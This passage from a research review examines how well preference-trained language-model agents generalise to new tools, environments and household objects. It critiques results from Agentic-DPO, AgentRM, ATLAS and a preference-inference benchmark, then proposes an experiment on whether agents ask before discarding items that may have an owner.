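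This result is weaker than it looks for two reasons. Some of the seven alterations give tools and arguments new names, which is close to the tool renaming in the training rewrites. The size of the advantage over SFT with rewriting is also uncertain. That method scores about 61% in this table but 81.1% on the same altered benchmark in the paper's main results, so Agentic-DPO's lead could be anywhere from about 4 to 25 points.

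None of these changes affects which action is right. They show that an agent can recognise a familiar decision in new wording, which is necessary but not sufficient for handling a new object.

When objects exist only as words, new wording is easy to mistake for new objects. Shridhar and colleagues also tested their agent on goals written by people, which contained 189 nouns absent from the training templates. Success fell from 19% to 8% in familiar rooms and from 10% to 3% in new ones. But many of the new nouns, such as "disc" and "refrigerator", are other names for familiar objects.

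### New websites, tools and environments

Mind2Web has separate splits for new tasks, new websites and new domains. Chen and Yuille report only the average over all three, on which Agentic-DPO beat ETO by nearly 8 points. That average shows the method works on tasks it did not train on, but it doesn't rule out a large drop in new domains.

In their other experiment, they trained a 9-billion-parameter model on ToolACE, a public collection of tool-use conversations, and then tested it without further training on a completely different dataset, the Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard (BFCL).

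| Training on ToolACE | BFCL, "non-live" part (%) | BFCL, "live" part (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 82.7 | 56.1 |
| Imitation (SFT) | 81.9 | 51.5 |
| Agentic-DPO | 84.2 | 57.2 |

Agentic-DPO beat SFT by 5.7 points on the live part, but it beat the untrained model by only 1.1. Most of its lead over SFT comes from imitation having made the model worse. Avoiding that harm is valuable in practice, but a 1.1-point gain is only weak evidence that the agent learned something from the ToolACE pairs that helps with unfamiliar tools.

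Xia, Fan and colleagues (2025), in *AgentRM*, found the same kind of harm. When they fine-tuned an agent on one environment, it improved there and got worse in the others. They therefore left the agent unchanged and trained a separate reward model on WebShop, ALFWorld and ScienceWorld. A tree search estimated how promising each history was, and the reward model learned to predict those estimates. At test time, the Llama-3-8B-Instruct agent attempted each task five times, and the reward model picked which attempt to keep.

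Xia and colleagues compared this "explicit" reward model with two alternatives. The "implicit" model scores each step by the same log-ratio as DPO but learns from final rewards rather than pairs. The other is a language model used as a judge without further training. The table covers the six environments that none of the reward models had trained on. The last row weights each score by the number of test tasks.

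| Environment | Tasks | One attempt | Explicit model, best of 5 | Implicit model, best of 5 | Judge, best of 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BabyAI (grid-world instructions) | 112 | 52.1 | 70.6 | 58.2 | 58.3 |
| Looking things up with tools | 60 | 76.1 | 82.1 | 81.2 | 83.1 |
| PDDL (planning puzzles) | 60 | 37.7 | 33.3 | 26.0 | 22.9 |
| Editing lists and sheets with tools | 40 | 41.6 | 43.9 | 38.8 | 41.9 |
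| Maze | 25 | 52.0 | 80.0 | 68.0 | 72.0 |
| Jericho (text adventures) | 20 | 22.5 | 30.0 | 23.3 | 20.3 |
| Weighted average | 317 | 50.7 | 60.5 | 52.6 | 52.9 |

Using the explicit reward model to choose among five attempts raised the average by nearly 10 points. The judge also chose among five attempts but gained only 2 points, so most of the improvement comes from what the reward model had learned rather than from having more attempts to choose from. Without BabyAI, which resembles two of the training environments, the improvement falls to 5 points.

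The implicit model's result matters more for preference optimisation. It achieved about three quarters of the explicit model's improvement in the three training environments, with a fine-tuned agent, but about a fifth in the new environments. This may be because a score made from the probabilities of particular words depends more on familiar wording than a direct prediction of success does. However, the two models also learned from different data, which could explain the drop instead.

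A reward model that works in new environments could also help find decision points there. Xia and colleagues tested theirs on pairs of histories in which one was clearly closer to the goal. It ranked 95% of the pairs correctly in the maze, 77% in BabyAI and 58% when editing lists and sheets, where guessing would give 50%. Changing the agent can also make the reward model less reliable. With Qwen2.5-14B as the agent instead of Llama, using the reward model lowered the score for looking things up from 80.0 to 48.3, although it raised the overall average.

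The same tests also cast doubt on how well training on selected steps carries over. ATLAS trains an agent to imitate only the steps that GPT-4o labels critical. The resulting agent scored 18.2 on Jericho and 15.8 on the planning puzzles, while the untrained model scored 22.5 and 37.7. ATLAS had done much better than the untrained model in the four held-out environments its developers chose, so how well the training carries over seems to depend heavily on the choice of held-out environments.

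### A preference moved to a new home

All these tests measure whether the agent completes its task. *Inferring the Unspoken* (Xu, Yang and colleagues, 2025) instead tests whether a person's preference about how to do things carries over to a new scene, which is closer to the kitchen example. Its benchmark has 290 preferences in 50 simulated homes, offices and shops. Some concern categories, such as which foods belong in the fridge, and others concern order, such as cleaning a surface before putting anything on it.

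In the study, a model sees three demonstrations of what someone did, receives a vague instruction such as "prepare an apple", and must name the preference that applies. The study involves no preference training. The demonstrations and the test share a room and its objects in the "familiar" condition, but only the preference in the "new" condition. The table gives the percentage of preferences each model named correctly.

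| Model | Input | Category, familiar | Category, new | Order, familiar | Order, new |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | Text | 95.0 | 92.5 | 86.9 | 78.0 |
| DeepSeek-v4-pro | Text | 95.2 | 91.3 | 86.4 | 76.5 |
| Gemini-3.1-Pro | Video | 65.9 | 63.3 | 68.2 | 52.1 |

Xu and colleagues conclude that a preference put into words doesn't depend on what a room looks like, while models that watch video partly tie the preference to the room. The larger drop for Gemini supports this. But the models with text input never saw an image and still lost 9 to 10 points on preferences about order, which for GPT-5.5 means about two thirds more errors. Something other than appearance must therefore make the new scenes harder. The experiment can't show whether the room or the objects are responsible, because they change together.

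Much of the nearly perfect performance on category preferences doesn't depend on the demonstrations. Without any demonstrations, GPT-5.5 named 82.0% of these preferences correctly, presumably from common sense about where things belong. For preferences about order, it named only 18.7% correctly without demonstrations, so the 78.0% in new scenes with demonstrations is much better evidence that the model carried over what it had seen.

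The same caution applies when an agent asks about a watch that never appeared in its preference training. The underlying language model already associates watches with owners, so the agent might have asked anyway. Finding out what preference training added requires comparing the agent's behaviour before and after it.

Stating the preference first also helped the models act on it. Xu and colleagues measured how many changes it would take to turn a model's plan into the right one. GPT-5.5's plans needed 14.0 changes on average when it planned directly from the demonstrations, 7.5 when it first wrote down the preference, and 5.0 when it was given the correct preference. This suggests that in preference pairs for agents, the reasoning before the preferred action could state the rule, such as asking before discarding anything that may belong to someone. Xu and colleagues didn't test whether training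 on such pairs improves transfer.

### Sparse contrast and new objects

No published experiment appears to test directly whether sparse contrast carries over to new objects better or worse than comparing whole trajectories, for safety preferences in household tasks or any other preferences. The closest evidence is indirect. Yu's agent broke fewer rules on held-out tasks after training on rule-marked pairs, but the tools and the policy were the same. BLPO pools evidence across different objects, but it uses hand-written categories.

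A simple model shows what to expect. Suppose the log-odds that the agent asks before discarding an item are the sum of a general tendency to ask, a part that depends on the object and a part that depends on the room. Training on single-action pairs raises all three. If the pairs cover $n$ objects and $m$ rooms equally, the three parts grow in the ratio $1 : 1/n : 1/m$, because every pair contributes to the general tendency but only some involve a particular object or room. The share of the change that reaches a new object in a new room is then

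$$\frac{1}{1 + 1/n + 1/m}$$

Take an agent that asks 20% of the time before training and 97% of the time afterwards, in the situations it trained on:

| Training pairs | Familiar object and room | New object, familiar room | New object, new room |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 object, 1 room | 97% | 86% | 56% |
| 10 objects, 1 room | 97% | 96% | 72% |
| 10 objects, 10 rooms | 97% | 96% | 93% |

Even with sparse contrast, the agent reads a history that describes the room, so it can learn to ask mainly in kitchens if all its pairs come from kitchens. Under these assumptions, variety in objects and rooms matters a great deal, and more pairs about the same earphones would not help.

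The model also shows that the rate of asking is a flawed measure of success, because a general tendency to ask raises it for sweet wrappers as much as for watches. The training data therefore need to include pairs in which throwing the item away without asking is preferred. These pairs cancel the general tendency, so the agent has to learn which features of an object matter. A real language model can do this better than the simple model, because it already represents a watch as more like a pair of earphones than like a wrapper.

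An experiment on sparse contrast would have to vary the share of neutral steps and the novelty of the objects separately. It could work like this:

1. In simulated homes, collect histories in which the agent is holding an item. In half of them the item may belong to someone, and in the other half it is rubbish. The preferred action is to ask in the first case and to discard in the second.
2. Make four versions of every pair from the same two actions. One contains only the actions. In the others, 1, 4 or 19 neutral steps follow, so that neutral steps make up 50%, 80% or 95% of each side.
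3. Train one agent on each version, with the same starting model, number of pairs and SFT anchor.
4. Test every agent with familiar and new types of object, in familiar and new rooms, while the names of the commands stay the same. The new types must be absent from the imitation data as well as from the pairs.
5. Measure how often the agent asks about items that may have an owner, how often it asks about rubbish, and how often it finishes the task. Take the same measurements before preference training.

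The results would help separate two explanations of why neutral steps do harm. If neutral steps only dilute the signal, they should shrink the change in the log-odds of asking by about the same proportion for familiar and new objects. If they lead the agent to learn false associations with the training rooms or objects, the reduction should be larger where everything is new. Neutral steps may also teach routine work, as defenders of whole trajectories argue. If so, agents trained with more of them would finish more tasks in new rooms.

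Such an experiment needs more test cases than ALFWorld offers. For two agents that ask about half the time, an 80% chance of detecting a difference of 10 percentage points requires about 390 decisions per agent in each condition. Detecting that the difference is 10 points larger for new objects than for familiar ones requires about 780 per agent per condition. Those decisions should involve many types of object, because 780 attempts with the same watch provide little evidence of how an agent would treat a child's drawing.

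The same design would work for physical hazards. An agent that has learned to dry its hands before touching a socket could be tested with a toaster or a hair dryer, along with a wooden spoon, which is safe to pick up with wet hands.
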